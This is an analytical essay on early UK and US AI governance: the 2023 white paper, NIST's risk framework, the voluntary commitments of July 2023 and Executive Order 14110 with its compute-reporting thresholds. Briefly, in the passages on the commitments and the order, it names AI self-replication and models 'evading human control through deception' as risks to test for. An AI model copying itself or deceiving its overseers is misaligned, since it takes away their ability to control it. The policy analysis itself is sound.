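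The "due regard" duty that ministers held in reserve would require a regulator to show that it had taken the principles into account, but the regulator could still decide that its field needed no action. Some regulators had told the government that they lacked a legal basis for considering the principles at all, so even this mild duty would have made some difference.

The larger coordinating role for central government consisted of seven functions, which the government would perform itself at first. They were to:

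- monitor whether the framework was working
- help regulators to apply the principles consistently
- assess risks across the whole economy
- support innovators, partly through a "sandbox" in which companies get help from regulators to bring new products to market
- inform businesses and the public
- scan the horizon for new developments
- keep British rules compatible with those of other countries.

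Ministers did not want a new AI regulator because they thought it would cause confusion and conflict with existing regulators' work. But they said an independent body might eventually take over the central functions.

The government planned to issue the principles to regulators within six months of publication and to find partners for the first central functions within a year. It expected a first version of all the functions, and a draft register of AI risks, to take at least a year, which meant late March 2024 at the earliest.

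The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023), dated six days before the white paper, estimated that the preferred option, though light, would still cost business a net £29.7 million a year. It put the option's net social value at minus £351.1 million, so the quantifiable costs exceeded the quantifiable benefits. An estimate like that gives ministers a reason to be wary of heavier regulation.

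### One sentence on existential risk

The white paper mentions existential risk in one sentence, in a box about the central risk function, the proposed unit for AI risks that no single regulator covers. The government wrote that the unit would allow it to monitor future risks, including "high impact but low probability" ones such as "existential risks posed by artificial general intelligence" and "AI biosecurity risks".

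The government did not define artificial general intelligence, which usually means a hypothetical AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. It also did not specify which biosecurity risks it meant, although the misuse of AI to make a pathogen is the obvious candidate. The text does not return to either subject.

Even so, it was significant that ministers accepted in March 2023, as official policy, that AI might threaten human existence and that some part of the state should keep watch. The government updated the web edition in August 2023, after public concern about extinction from AI had grown sharply, but its correction slip lists only changes to consultation questions. The sentence is the same in the March PDF, as are the passages on foundation models discussed below.

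The phrase "low probability" is the weakest part of the sentence. Ministers gave neither a source nor an estimate for it, although the paper has 179 footnotes. They also applied it to two very different risks. Someone could reasonably think that extinction through artificial general intelligence is improbable and still expect AI to make biological attacks easier within a few years.

In the next sentence, the government wrote that a pro-innovation approach "involves tolerating a certain degree of risk rather than intervening in all cases". That is reasonable for most products, but this sentence directly follows a mention of existential risk, and it is unclear how much of that risk ministers were prepared to tolerate.

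The unit would use the monitoring to identify, assess and prioritise risks. If a priority risk fell outside every regulator's remit, the unit would suggest measures to close the gap, such as widening one regulator's remit, but ministers or Parliament would have to act on them. The government also promised to publish proposals within a year for evaluating the framework, including any "thresholds or triggers" for further intervention. Monitoring could therefore lead to binding rules, but the government had not yet decided how serious the risks would have to be.

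Elsewhere in the white paper, the examples of harm are much like the Blueprint's. They include a deepfake pornographic video, a biased loan offer and an AI assistant that recommends a dangerous activity found on the internet. The example closest to later concerns about frontier AI is unskilled hackers using language models to produce phishing campaigns that deliver malicious software.

When Michelle Donelan presented the white paper to the House of Commons, she spoke of damage to physical and mental health, unacceptable safety risks and threats to human rights (*2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*, Donelan, 2023). She did not mention existential risk or biosecurity, the larger risks that the white paper touched on.

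### How much responsibility should developers have?

The UK government started from the sensible general rule that legal responsibility should go to those "best able to identify, assess and mitigate AI risks effectively". The developer is surely best placed to do this for a language model's dangerous abilities in most cases. A bank that builds a product on the model, for example, usually cannot retrain it and may know little about how the developer trained it.

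But in the next paragraph, paragraph 81, ministers warned against giving foundation model developers too much responsibility, because third parties could use the models in many contexts. They wrote that too much responsibility "would hamper innovation".

The warning against giving developers "too much" responsibility has some merit. A developer cannot foresee everything that customers will do with a general-purpose model, and a company that had to answer for all of it might release nothing. But a developer can find out some things for itself, including whether its model gives detailed help with making a pathogen. Ministers did not distinguish between responsibility for other people's uses and responsibility for what the model can do.

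Some respondents to the 2022 consultation had made the opposite argument, also to promote innovation. They said that foundation models often come from large companies, so placing obligations on those companies would reduce the burden on smaller businesses that build on the models and would increase competition. The government replied that regulators were best placed to begin allocating liability in their own sectors. That does not really answer the respondents, since a foundation model is not confined to one sector.

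The government left liability law unchanged for the time being and promised to seek advice from lawyers and technical experts. It said it would pay particular attention to foundation models, especially open-source ones, which developers publish for anyone to use and adapt.

In paragraph 91, the white paper also mentioned alignment, the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It noted that developers were exploring ways to "embed alignment theory into their models". A footnote cited Conjecture and Anthropic, two AI companies that work on safety, so the government was at least aware of the concern that an AI system might pursue the wrong goals. The government called the research important and said it would need to work closely with the people doing it, but did not ask developers to show that their methods worked.

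### "Premature" rules and a proposal to count compute

The clearest statement on the most advanced models is in a case study about large language models. "At this point", the UK government wrote, "it would be premature to take specific regulatory action" on foundation models. It feared that such action would stifle innovation, prevent companies from adopting AI and distort the British industry. (By February 2024 the government expected that all countries would eventually want some mandatory rules for highly capable general-purpose systems, as Ritchie and colleagues recount.)

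Ministers had a reasonable case for waiting. Researchers did not agree on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do, so early rules might have addressed the wrong problems. Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, had also warned in a review of digital regulation that rushing to regulate AI could stifle innovation. But this uncertainty was a better reason to delay detailed safety rules than to delay rules requiring companies to share information, because sharing information would have reduced the uncertainty.

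The government seems to have partly accepted this. In the same case study, it suggested monitoring language models by the compute used to train them, which it considered far easier to measure and control than data or talent. The law might also require developers to report models "over a certain size". The footnote cites evidence that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had submitted to a government review of computing in 2022. Ministers cautioned that compute might become a less useful guide to who has access to powerful models if development became increasingly open-source, since thousands of companies can download a model that only one has paid to train.

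The proposal contained no threshold, and "size" might mean either the number of operations used in training or the number of learned values in the finished model, although the context suggests operations. Ministers did not say what developers would report, to whom, or when. The timing matters because officials would have months to ask questions if developers reported before training, whereas a report after release would do little more than help them keep count of models.

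Even so, the reporting duty was the most far-reaching idea in the white paper. It would fall on developers, unlike the "due regard" duty, which would fall on regulators. It would also depend on the model rather than its use, so a company would have to report a large enough model even if nobody had found a use for it yet. That departs from the principle behind the rest of the framework, which is to regulate "the use – not the technology".

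The government then consulted on the idea in cautious terms. Question F2 asked only whether respondents agreed that measuring compute was "a potential tool" that the government might consider for governing foundation models. Respondents could agree and still oppose any reporting duty. The consultation had more than thirty questions, and two others asked about legal responsibility for foundation models and better ways to govern them.

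Outside experts were somewhat encouraged by these passages. The AI Council, which advised ministers, had called in December 2022 for the government to quickly identify what foundation models meant for policy. It later welcomed the white paper and the new Foundation Model Taskforce. In its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT*, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was pleased that the government recognised that foundation models might need different regulation from sector-specific applications.

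### A worked example: one developer, several regulators

Suppose a British company trains a large language model and sells access to it. Four customers use it to build a tool that helps doctors with diagnosis, an assistant that assesses loan applications, a program that shortlists job applicants and a website that drafts wills. Who supervises the company that made the model?

The company is clearly within the framework's scope. The UK government wrote that large language models are both adaptive and autonomous, and its term "AI supplier" includes anyone who plays a role in developing or training an AI system. So the five principles describe how the company ought to behave. But they have practical effect only through a regulator, and the regulators mostly deal with the customers:

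| Product built on the model | Regulator | What the regulator examines |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Whether the tool is safe as a medical device |
| Loan assistant | Financial Conduct Authority | How the lender treats its customers |
| Shortlisting program | Equality and Human Rights Commission, employment agency inspectorate | Whether it discriminates against applicants |
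| Will-writing website | No legal services regulator | Nothing, because writing wills is not one of the six legal activities they oversee |

The last row comes from the government's example of a gap. Even the other three regulators would encounter the model only in products that others had built on it. If the same fault appeared in all of those products, each regulator would be responsible for part of the problem, but none would have authority over its source. Ministers recognised that a defect in a foundation model could quickly affect everything built on it.

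The Information Commissioner's Office comes closest to supervising the developer directly, because data protection law covers the use of personal data in training. It could ask whether the company had handled people's data fairly, but that is a separate matter from whether the model can explain how to grow a virus. The government reached the same conclusion about regulators in general, writing that language models were "unlikely to be directly 'caught' within the remit of any single regulator".

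The government said that regulators might issue guidance and requirements for the developers of language models. But it had no plans to extend any regulator's remit, and it warned in a footnote that a regulator that enforced a principle beyond its powers might face a legal challenge. The medicines regulator, for example, could set conditions for language models in medical devices, but it could hardly order a developer to test a general-purpose chatbot for knowledge of weapons. Many regulators also lacked staff who understood AI, mainly because they could not recruit them.

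Suppose the developer tests its model and finds that it gives a novice serious help with making a pathogen. Under the white paper, the developer would not have to run the test, tell anyone the result or delay the release. Existing law would still apply to the company, but none of the laws that ministers described would require it to look for such an ability. Victims might be able to sue afterwards, although the government admitted that it was unclear how the law on civil wrongs would apply to products containing AI.

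The company could choose to tell the government. The central risk function might then prioritise the problem and suggest a remedy. But the government was not proposing legislation, so the function would have no new power to demand the test results or stop the release. The later duty of "due regard" would not help, because it would bind only regulators. Only the compute proposal would put the company itself under a new duty, and as described, officials would learn the model's size but not the test results.

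Ministers had been willing to fill a similar gap for self-driving vehicles. Existing road safety rules work by licensing human drivers, and the UK government said they were "not fit for purpose" when software does the driving. It had already published a separate plan for such vehicles. Ministers may have treated them differently because a self-driving car has a definite use, so the Department for Transport could take charge of it. No department or regulator was as obvious a choice to oversee language models.

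Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat who had chaired the House of Lords committee on AI, criticised the framework on similar grounds. Ritchie and colleagues quote him predicting "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators" and a "complete failure to regulate AI development where there is no regulator". The example of the language model developer supports his criticism about development. "Toothless" is a less fair description of how uses of AI would be regulated, since some regulators could already impose fines under existing law.

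The Blueprint would have asked more of this developer than the white paper did. It asked developers directly, though without legal force, to test a system before release and not to use it while it posed a serious risk that they could not reduce. The white paper addressed regulators, and this developer did not have one. But the Blueprint never mentioned biological weapons or existential risk. Its wording is broad enough to cover them, but it gave no office the job of watching for them. The white paper named both and assigned them to the government's central risk function to monitor, with a first version of that function due a year or more after the paper's publication.

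## Were catastrophic AI risks recognised elsewhere in the two governments?

Both governments recognised catastrophic AI risks elsewhere. Eighteen months before the white paper, British ministers wrote that they took the long-term risk from artificial general intelligence seriously. Within four months of the Blueprint's publication, the US Commerce Department had restricted China's access to advanced chips, Congress had ordered an assessment of threats to civilisation, and a federal standards institute had advised developers to stop work on AI systems that pose catastrophic risks.

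Both governments knew of catastrophic AI risks, so ignorance cannot explain why the Blueprint and the white paper contain so little about them. Division of labour is a better explanation for the US, where separate agencies dealt with rival states, disasters and technical standards. It is a much weaker explanation for Britain, where the same office was responsible for assessing long-term risk and developing the new approach to regulation.

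### Britain's promises of September 2021

The UK Government's *National AI Strategy* (2021) is a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower", and most of it is about skills, investment and helping businesses to adopt AI. In a short passage on long-term safety near the end, the government wrote that it took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously, along with the unforeseeable changes that a system with unintended goals would mean for Britain and the world. Ministers later called existential risk improbable in the white paper, but the strategy's passage contains no such qualification.

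In an earlier passage, the government said that its "first focus" was the effects of existing systems. It admitted that artificial general intelligence might seem like science fiction, but said that people well inside the field also worried about it. It took the "firm stance" that somebody had to watch how the technology developed and steer it in a peaceful direction.

This was a marked change of tone. Ritchie and colleagues recount that in 2018 a House of Lords committee had considered the prospect of superintelligent machines and decided that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". Boris Johnson had brought up "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019, but no policy immediately followed. The 2021 strategy attached actions to the concern:

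- Within six months, the government would set up medium- and long-term horizon scanning to make itself more aware of AI safety.
- The Office for AI, the government's AI policy team, would coordinate work across departments to assess long-term risks. This would include checking how much technical expertise the government had.
- Over twelve months or more, officials would work with defence and national security bodies and leading researchers to learn how to "anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks".

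The strategy was government policy, but these three commitments put no duty on anyone outside government and bound the government itself only weakly. All three were commitments to learn more, and none involved examining a particular company's model. The main concern was the capability of future models, whether the harm came from "bad actors" using them or from faults in the technology itself.

The strongest legal tool the government mentioned was the National Security and Investment Act, which lets ministers intervene when someone tries to buy a company in a sensitive field such as AI. The Act gave them some control over who could own a British AI developer, but not over what the developer built.

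Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had worked on these risks for years. They commended the government for recognising its responsibility to anticipate and manage unprecedented risks, and said it now had to fund the commitments in its next spending review.

### Did Britain keep them?

There is little public evidence that the government did so before the white paper. It published a progress report, *National AI Strategy: AI Action Plan* (2022), on 18 July 2022, the same day as its policy paper on regulation. The six-month deadline for horizon scanning had passed about four months earlier. The report covers at least six of the strategy's ten actions on governance, including a standard for transparency about government algorithms and a policy on AI in defence. It does not mention horizon scanning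 for AI safety, the assessment of long-term risks or the work on catastrophic risks. It lists £8.5 million for research on AI ethics and regulation, but no money for the safety work that Ord and Ó hÉigeartaigh had wanted the government to fund.

An omission from a progress report is weak evidence. The government also left out a promised update to its guidance on AI ethics in the public sector, so it was not singling out catastrophic risk. Any work with the security services might have gone ahead unannounced. The government had promised to update the plan every year, but the next update was not due until after the white paper.

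The regulation papers are better evidence. In July 2022, officials wrote that the new framework would need some form of horizon scanning, as if there were none to build on. In March 2023, ministers listed horizon scanning among the functions they still had to set up, and assigned responsibility for existential risk to a unit that did not yet exist. If a team had already been assessing these risks, the white paper was the obvious place to mention it. Most likely, the government had made little progress on the public part of its promise, though some officials may have been studying the problem.

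Work outside safety was delayed too. The white paper was due in early 2022 under the strategy, but it came out about a year late.

The Office for AI, which was responsible for coordinating the assessment of long-term risks, also published the July 2022 policy paper. This makes it harder to excuse that the paper did not explain how its advice to regulators about hypothetical risks fitted with the office's own work on long-term ones. There may have been a reasonable answer, such as that sector regulators were the wrong people for the job, but in that case the office needed to say who should do it instead.

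### An American commission on "winning the AI era"

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an independent body, to advise lawmakers and the president. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, led its 15 members. The commission approved its final report on 1 March 2021, 19 months before the Blueprint. It attached draft laws and executive orders, which would have force only if Congress or the president adopted them.

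In their *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Schmidt and Work warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Inside Defense, a trade publication, noted that the commission framed most of its findings in terms of competition with China. The commission's advice on domestic rules followed from this focus on a rival state. According to Ritchie and colleagues, it urged caution about regulation and suggested lawmakers consider easier routes to innovation and more flexible rules.

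In *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, one of the report's opening chapters, the commission observed that AI systems could now write text "almost indistinguishable from human prose", which few people would have predicted five years earlier. It cited the GPT-3 paper in a footnote and took the advance as a sign that AI is hard to forecast. It still described existing systems as having deep but narrow abilities, unlike those of people, and expected the next decade of research to focus largely on making AI more robust and better at working with humans.

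The commission dealt with accidents in a separate chapter, *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*. It wrote that AI systems were often brittle at the edges of their competence, that those edges were hard to identify in advance, and that the older methods of testing military and intelligence software could not give enough assurance. To help agencies catch critical flaws in time to prevent "inadvertent disasters", it recommended continuous testing, including aggressive stress tests. It also recommended a full-time official for responsible AI in every department critical to national security, at a time when only the Defense Department had one.

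The commission's advice about dangerous AI was serious, but it mostly concerned the government's own systems. The recommendations would apply to a targeting program bought by the Air Force, but not to a chatbot that a private company released to the public. The exception was a recommendation that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) develop and regularly update standards, measurements and tools that anyone could use to judge an AI model.

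The commission warned that AI might help someone engineer a deadlier pathogen, and it wanted the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons. But it treated these catastrophic risks mainly as defence problems, and its work did not lead Congress to put any agency in charge of inspecting commercial models.

### Chip controls three days after the Blueprint

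On 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In a press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said China was using such chips and supercomputers to produce advanced weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and better military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. One official added that China wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using its computing power to track its own citizens.

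The controls mainly require a company to get a licence from the bureau before it exports certain high-performance chips, supplies items for a supercomputer in China, or supplies a Chinese factory that makes chips above a given level of sophistication. For logic chips, which do the calculations, that level was the generation known as 16 or 14 nanometres. The bureau would normally refuse a licence for a factory with Chinese owners and decide case by case for one owned by a multinational. It also restricted what American citizens and companies could do to help such factories.

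These rules were binding, unlike the Blueprint. Berkeley Lab noted in *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing and Supercomputer Industry* that the bureau issued them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as an "interim final rule". Such a rule can take effect before the agency considers public comments. The first restrictions applied on the day of the announcement, and the last took effect two weeks later.

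Ritchie and colleagues suggest that Washington was "perhaps anticipating the release of ChatGPT". The bureau's stated reasons do not support this, and its press release does not mention language models. But officials understood that computing power matters for capable AI. The bureau said that in the preceding months it had also restricted particular companies' trade in chips "essential for highly capable artificial intelligence applications".

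The Biden administration was thus ready to write and enforce precise technical thresholds for the hardware behind advanced AI in the same week that its science office published the Blueprint, which contained none. The hardware controls were aimed at a rival state and did not limit how many of the same chips an American company could buy for use at home, or what it could train with them.

The chip controls are the best evidence for a division of labour. The Blueprint's exemption for national security left defence and intelligence work to other agencies, and with the chip controls another agency was addressing a security problem. But neither the exemption nor the controls covered an American company that trained a dangerous model in America.

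### A law on catastrophes of every kind

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It directs the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the next 30 years. The threats it lists include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The last item, intentional or accidental threats from emerging technologies, covers AI without naming it.

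This was a statute, the strongest instrument available, and it referred explicitly to existential risk, which Congress defined as the potential for human extinction. The Act required officials to estimate the dangers, report within a year and plan how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, but it gave them no power to question AI developers or test models. It was also unlikely to influence the white paper or any other policy of early 2023, since the first report was not due until December 2023.

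It covers both accidents and deliberate attacks, and is not specifically about rival states or the capability of models. This approach makes sense for the head of a disaster agency, because survivors need food and water whatever caused the catastrophe. The approach is less useful for prevention, which depends on the cause.

### NIST on when to stop

The closest thing to guidance for frontier developers came from NIST, the part of the Commerce Department that develops technical standards. Congress had asked for an AI risk framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and the security commission had wanted more such work from NIST. NIST released the framework, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT came out and two months before the white paper.

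The framework is voluntary advice for any organisation that designs, develops, deploys or uses AI. It divides the work into four functions. An organisation first sets up policies and responsibilities ("govern"), then works out the context and possible effects of a system ("map"), assesses the risks ("measure") and decides what to do about them ("manage").

NIST mentioned catastrophic risk when discussing which risks to deal with first. It considered risk unacceptable when, for example, significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". In such cases, it wrote, an organisation should safely stop building and using the system until it can control the risks.

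The Blueprint advised against using a system that unintentionally endangered others until someone could reduce the risk. NIST went further and wanted the developer to stop building it as well. For a frontier model the difference is large, because a developer that keeps training a dangerous model but delays its release still has to worry about theft and about what its own staff do with it.

NIST also dealt with uncertainty better than the British department had six months earlier. The department had wanted to concentrate on issues with "clear evidence of real risk". NIST pointed out that being unable to measure a risk properly does not show whether the risk is high or low.

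Even so, the instruction to stop is much weaker than it looks. NIST left each organisation to define a reasonable level of risk for itself where no law or industry guideline set one. The passage gives no example of a catastrophic risk and no test for whether one is "present". If a developer found that its chatbot gave a novice some help with making a pathogen, it could follow the framework conscientiously, decide that the risk was tolerable and carry on.

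Some of NIST's advice on priorities also fits frontier AI badly. NIST suggested that organisations might initially give lower priority to systems that interact only with other computers and learn from non-sensitive data, such as measurements of the physical environment. A program that designs proteins for other laboratory software might qualify, although it could be more dangerous than a customer-service chatbot trained on personal data. NIST added that organisations should reassess such systems regularly because they could still affect safety later.

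While NIST was drafting its framework, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022), which proposed ways to address AI risks with "very high or catastrophic consequences at societal scale". Such work may have influenced the passage on stopping, but that passage is a single sentence in a general framework. NIST did not publish draft guidance on the misuse of powerful foundation models, including for biological and chemical weapons, until July 2024.

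### Who was responsible for the developers?

Return to the company whose chatbot can help someone to start an epidemic, and suppose that it is about to release the chatbot in March 2023. The bodies behind these papers could have done little about it:

| Body | Its task | What it could do about the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| UK Office for AI | Coordinate the assessment of long-term AI risks | Warn ministers, if it learned of the danger |
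| NSCAI | Advise the president and Congress | Nothing, since it had already reported |
| Bureau of Industry and Security | License exports of chips and related equipment | Keep advanced chips from a Chinese developer |
| Department of Homeland Security and its disaster agency | Assess catastrophic risks of all kinds | Discuss the danger in a later report |
| NIST | Write voluntary guidance | Advise the company to stop |

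Only the chip controls could have stopped an AI developer from doing anything, and only if the developer was Chinese. This is probably because the Commerce Department already had a statute, an enforcement staff and long experience of keeping military technology from rivals, and could add AI chips to that system with some new technical definitions. Neither government had a comparable system for general-purpose models that American or British companies built at home, so supervising those models would have required new powers, or at least a new institution.

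This was arguably normal, since governments often study a new danger before they regulate it, and in early 2023 nobody had shown that a chatbot could give serious help with a biological weapon. In practice, the job of looking for such evidence fell to the developers. OpenAI chose the outside experts who probed GPT-4 before its launch, and it decided what to do about their findings. Shortly before his AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, observed that the only people testing frontier models were the companies that made them. According to Ritchie and colleagues, the institute that Britain set up that month was the first government body in the world with the job of testing such models.

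## How quickly did the United States move beyond the Blueprint?

The Biden administration issued an executive order covering weapons and large training runs about thirteen months after the Blueprint, which discusses neither. In between, senior officials met the heads of four AI companies and obtained voluntary promises from fifteen.

| Date | Step | Days after the Blueprint | Days after ChatGPT |
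|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | White House meeting with four chief executives | 212 | 155 |
| 21 July 2023 | Voluntary commitments from seven companies | 290 | 233 |
| 12 September 2023 | Commitments from eight more companies | 343 | 286 |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 | 391 | 334 |
| 1 November 2023 | Announcement of the US AI Safety Institute | 393 | 336 |
| 28 January 2024 | Deadline for the order's reporting duties | 481 | 424 |

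### The meeting of 4 May 2023

Vice President Kamala Harris and other officials met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and President Biden dropped by. The White House (2023) reported that they had discussed how open companies should be about their systems, how to check that the systems are safe, and how to secure them against attacks.

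The Blueprint had already covered openness and safety checks, but security against attackers was mostly new. The guest list had also widened, with Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, attending alongside Arati Prabhakar, who ran the office that wrote the Blueprint.

That morning the White House had also released a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New Actions to Promote Responsible AI Innovation* (2023). It lists biosecurity and cybersecurity among the national security concerns raised by AI, and mentions that government experts were helping leading AI companies protect their models and networks. The Blueprint contains nothing on either subject.

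Most of the day's announcements were closer to the Blueprint. The National Science Foundation would spend $140 million on seven new research institutes. The White House budget office would draft a policy on how federal agencies use AI. At least seven developers, including OpenAI and Google, agreed to let thousands of people test their existing models at DEF CON, a hacker conference, partly to see how well the models fitted the Blueprint's principles.

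Officials asked the four chief executives to act in line with the Blueprint and NIST's risk framework, but the executives committed only to further talks. The White House was therefore still asking frontier developers to follow the Blueprint seven months after publishing it.

*Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs* (Harris, 2023) warned that AI could "dramatically increase threats to safety and security" as well as infringe civil rights. But neither the fact sheet nor the White House's account of the meeting describes a catastrophe. Judged by what the administration said, 4 May is at best an early and rather vague date for the move beyond the Blueprint.

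### The voluntary commitments of 21 July 2023

Eleven weeks later, Biden brought seven companies to the White House to announce eight commitments. That day's fact sheet, copied in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

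The first commitment was to red-team new models, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. Both the company's staff and outside experts would take part. The companies promised to give significant attention to five subjects:

- whether a model lowers the barriers to developing or using biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- whether it helps someone to find and exploit weaknesses in software
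- what it can do when connected to other systems and tools, including physical ones
- whether it can copy itself
- bias, discrimination and other risks to society.

The Blueprint had also asked for testing before release, but it left each developer to identify the dangers to test for. The question about weapons is a better test for a dangerous chatbot than the Blueprint's comparison with human performance. The item on copying is probably the first sign in these White House papers of concern about a system escaping its developer's control.

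Under the second commitment, companies would share information with one another and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They would set up or join a forum to develop common standards for frontier AI safety. The Blueprint had asked organisations to report to the public, but it had not proposed a similar way for competing developers to share information with one another.

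The third commitment was to protect the weights of unreleased models. Companies would treat them as core intellectual property, store them securely, limit access to staff who needed it and watch for insiders who might leak them. This filled one of the Blueprint's clearest gaps. The commitment still allowed companies to publish their weights, as Meta later did with Llama 3.

Fourth, companies would reward outsiders who found and reported faults. This commitment was weaker than the full access the Blueprint had requested for independent evaluators, because a company can pay for reports of faults without giving anyone special access.

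The fifth commitment covered AI-generated images, video and sound, but not text. Companies would develop watermarks or other means to show where such content came from, and tools to check whether their own systems had made it. The Blueprint's notice principle addressed the slightly different problem of telling people that a system was affecting them.

Sixth, companies would publish reports on significant new models, covering their limits, their effects on fairness and the results of safety tests. They could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if publishing them would be irresponsible. The Blueprint had allowed similar withholding where national security was at stake.

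The last two commitments were the least specific. Companies would prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy, and develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change. Discrimination and privacy were the Blueprint's main subjects, and it had set out detailed expectations on both, but the companies mostly promised research.

The commitments were also narrow. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only generative models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", which then included GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. This exempted every model the public could already use, and a company could release a new model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it under the commitments.

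Eight more companies joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), changed the scope for these companies, covering new models more powerful than the company's own best model. This makes sense for companies behind the frontier, which might otherwise have promised very little.

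Nobody could enforce these promises. The Centre for the Governance of AI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out another weakness, which is that they do not explain how the results of red-teaming should affect a decision to release a model. The Blueprint was stronger on this point because it stated that testing might lead a company not to deploy a system.

Still, 21 July is the best date for when the White House moved beyond the Blueprint in words. By then it had published a text, agreed with the main developers, that named weapons, self-copying models and stolen weights. It had also called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations and was already preparing an executive order.

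### What developers had to report under Executive Order 14110

Biden signed the order 101 days later, on 30 October 2023. *Executive Order 14110* (2023) takes up 36 pages in the Federal Register, many of them about jobs, immigration, health care and the government's own use of AI. Most of the provisions on frontier models are in the fourth of its thirteen sections.

They rely on the term "dual-use foundation model", which means a model that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (weights) and is useful in many contexts. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

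A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. That is sensible, because someone who steals the model may be able to remove the safeguards.

To reach private companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence, including a power to collect information. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce, Gina Raimondo, to require reports within 90 days from any company that was developing a potential dual-use foundation model or showed that it intended to. The companies would have to keep the government informed about:

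- training that was under way or planned, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to make the model safer.

The first two had no counterpart in the Blueprint, and the order also covered models that a company never meant to release.

Companies were to report the results of tests that followed NIST guidelines, which NIST had 270 days to write, until 26 July 2024. Until then, they had to hand over the results of any red-teaming they had already done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and self-replication. These topics are close to those in the July 2023 commitments.

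This was a limited duty to report. Under the interim rule, a developer that had never tested its model for help with biological weapons would have had no result to disclose. Developers also did not need permission to train or release a model, however bad the results were. The reporting duty and the July commitments worked better together, because the companies that had made the commitments had promised to run the tests and would now have to share the results.

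### Where the thresholds lay

Raimondo was to define which models and computing clusters the duties covered, and to update the definition regularly. Until she did, the order set three thresholds:

| What triggers a report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
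| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre with very fast connections |

The white paper had suggested a similar duty seven months earlier, but without a number or a date. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that an American company above the 10²⁶ threshold would "spend a lot of time dealing with government agencies".

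How large is a model at that threshold? A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, a token being a short piece of text. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That agrees with the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It is 38% of the general threshold, so Meta would not have had to report the model, even though training it took almost 50 times as much compute as training the largest version of Llama 2.

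If the same model had been trained on as many as 41 trillion tokens, it would have used 9.96 × 10²⁵ operations, just below the threshold. With 42 trillion, it would have used 1.02 × 10²⁶, just above, and the developer would have had to submit the full set of reports to the government. The two models would probably be almost indistinguishable in use. Any numerical threshold has this problem, but it lets a company plan a training run to end slightly below the threshold.

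Outsiders can't do this calculation for most commercial models because the developers don't publish the numbers, so under the order the government would have depended on the developers' own counts. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, or one and a half times the threshold. It calls the estimate speculative and gives a likely range of 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, so the model may have been above or below the threshold.

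The threshold was well above the models of the time. In its data on notable models, Epoch AI found none above 10²⁶ until Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, the month after President Trump revoked the order. The duty probably still applied to xAI before the revocation, because it covered planned and ongoing training and a run of that size takes a long time. Extrapolating from the trend, Epoch AI expected about 30 models above the threshold by the start of 2027.

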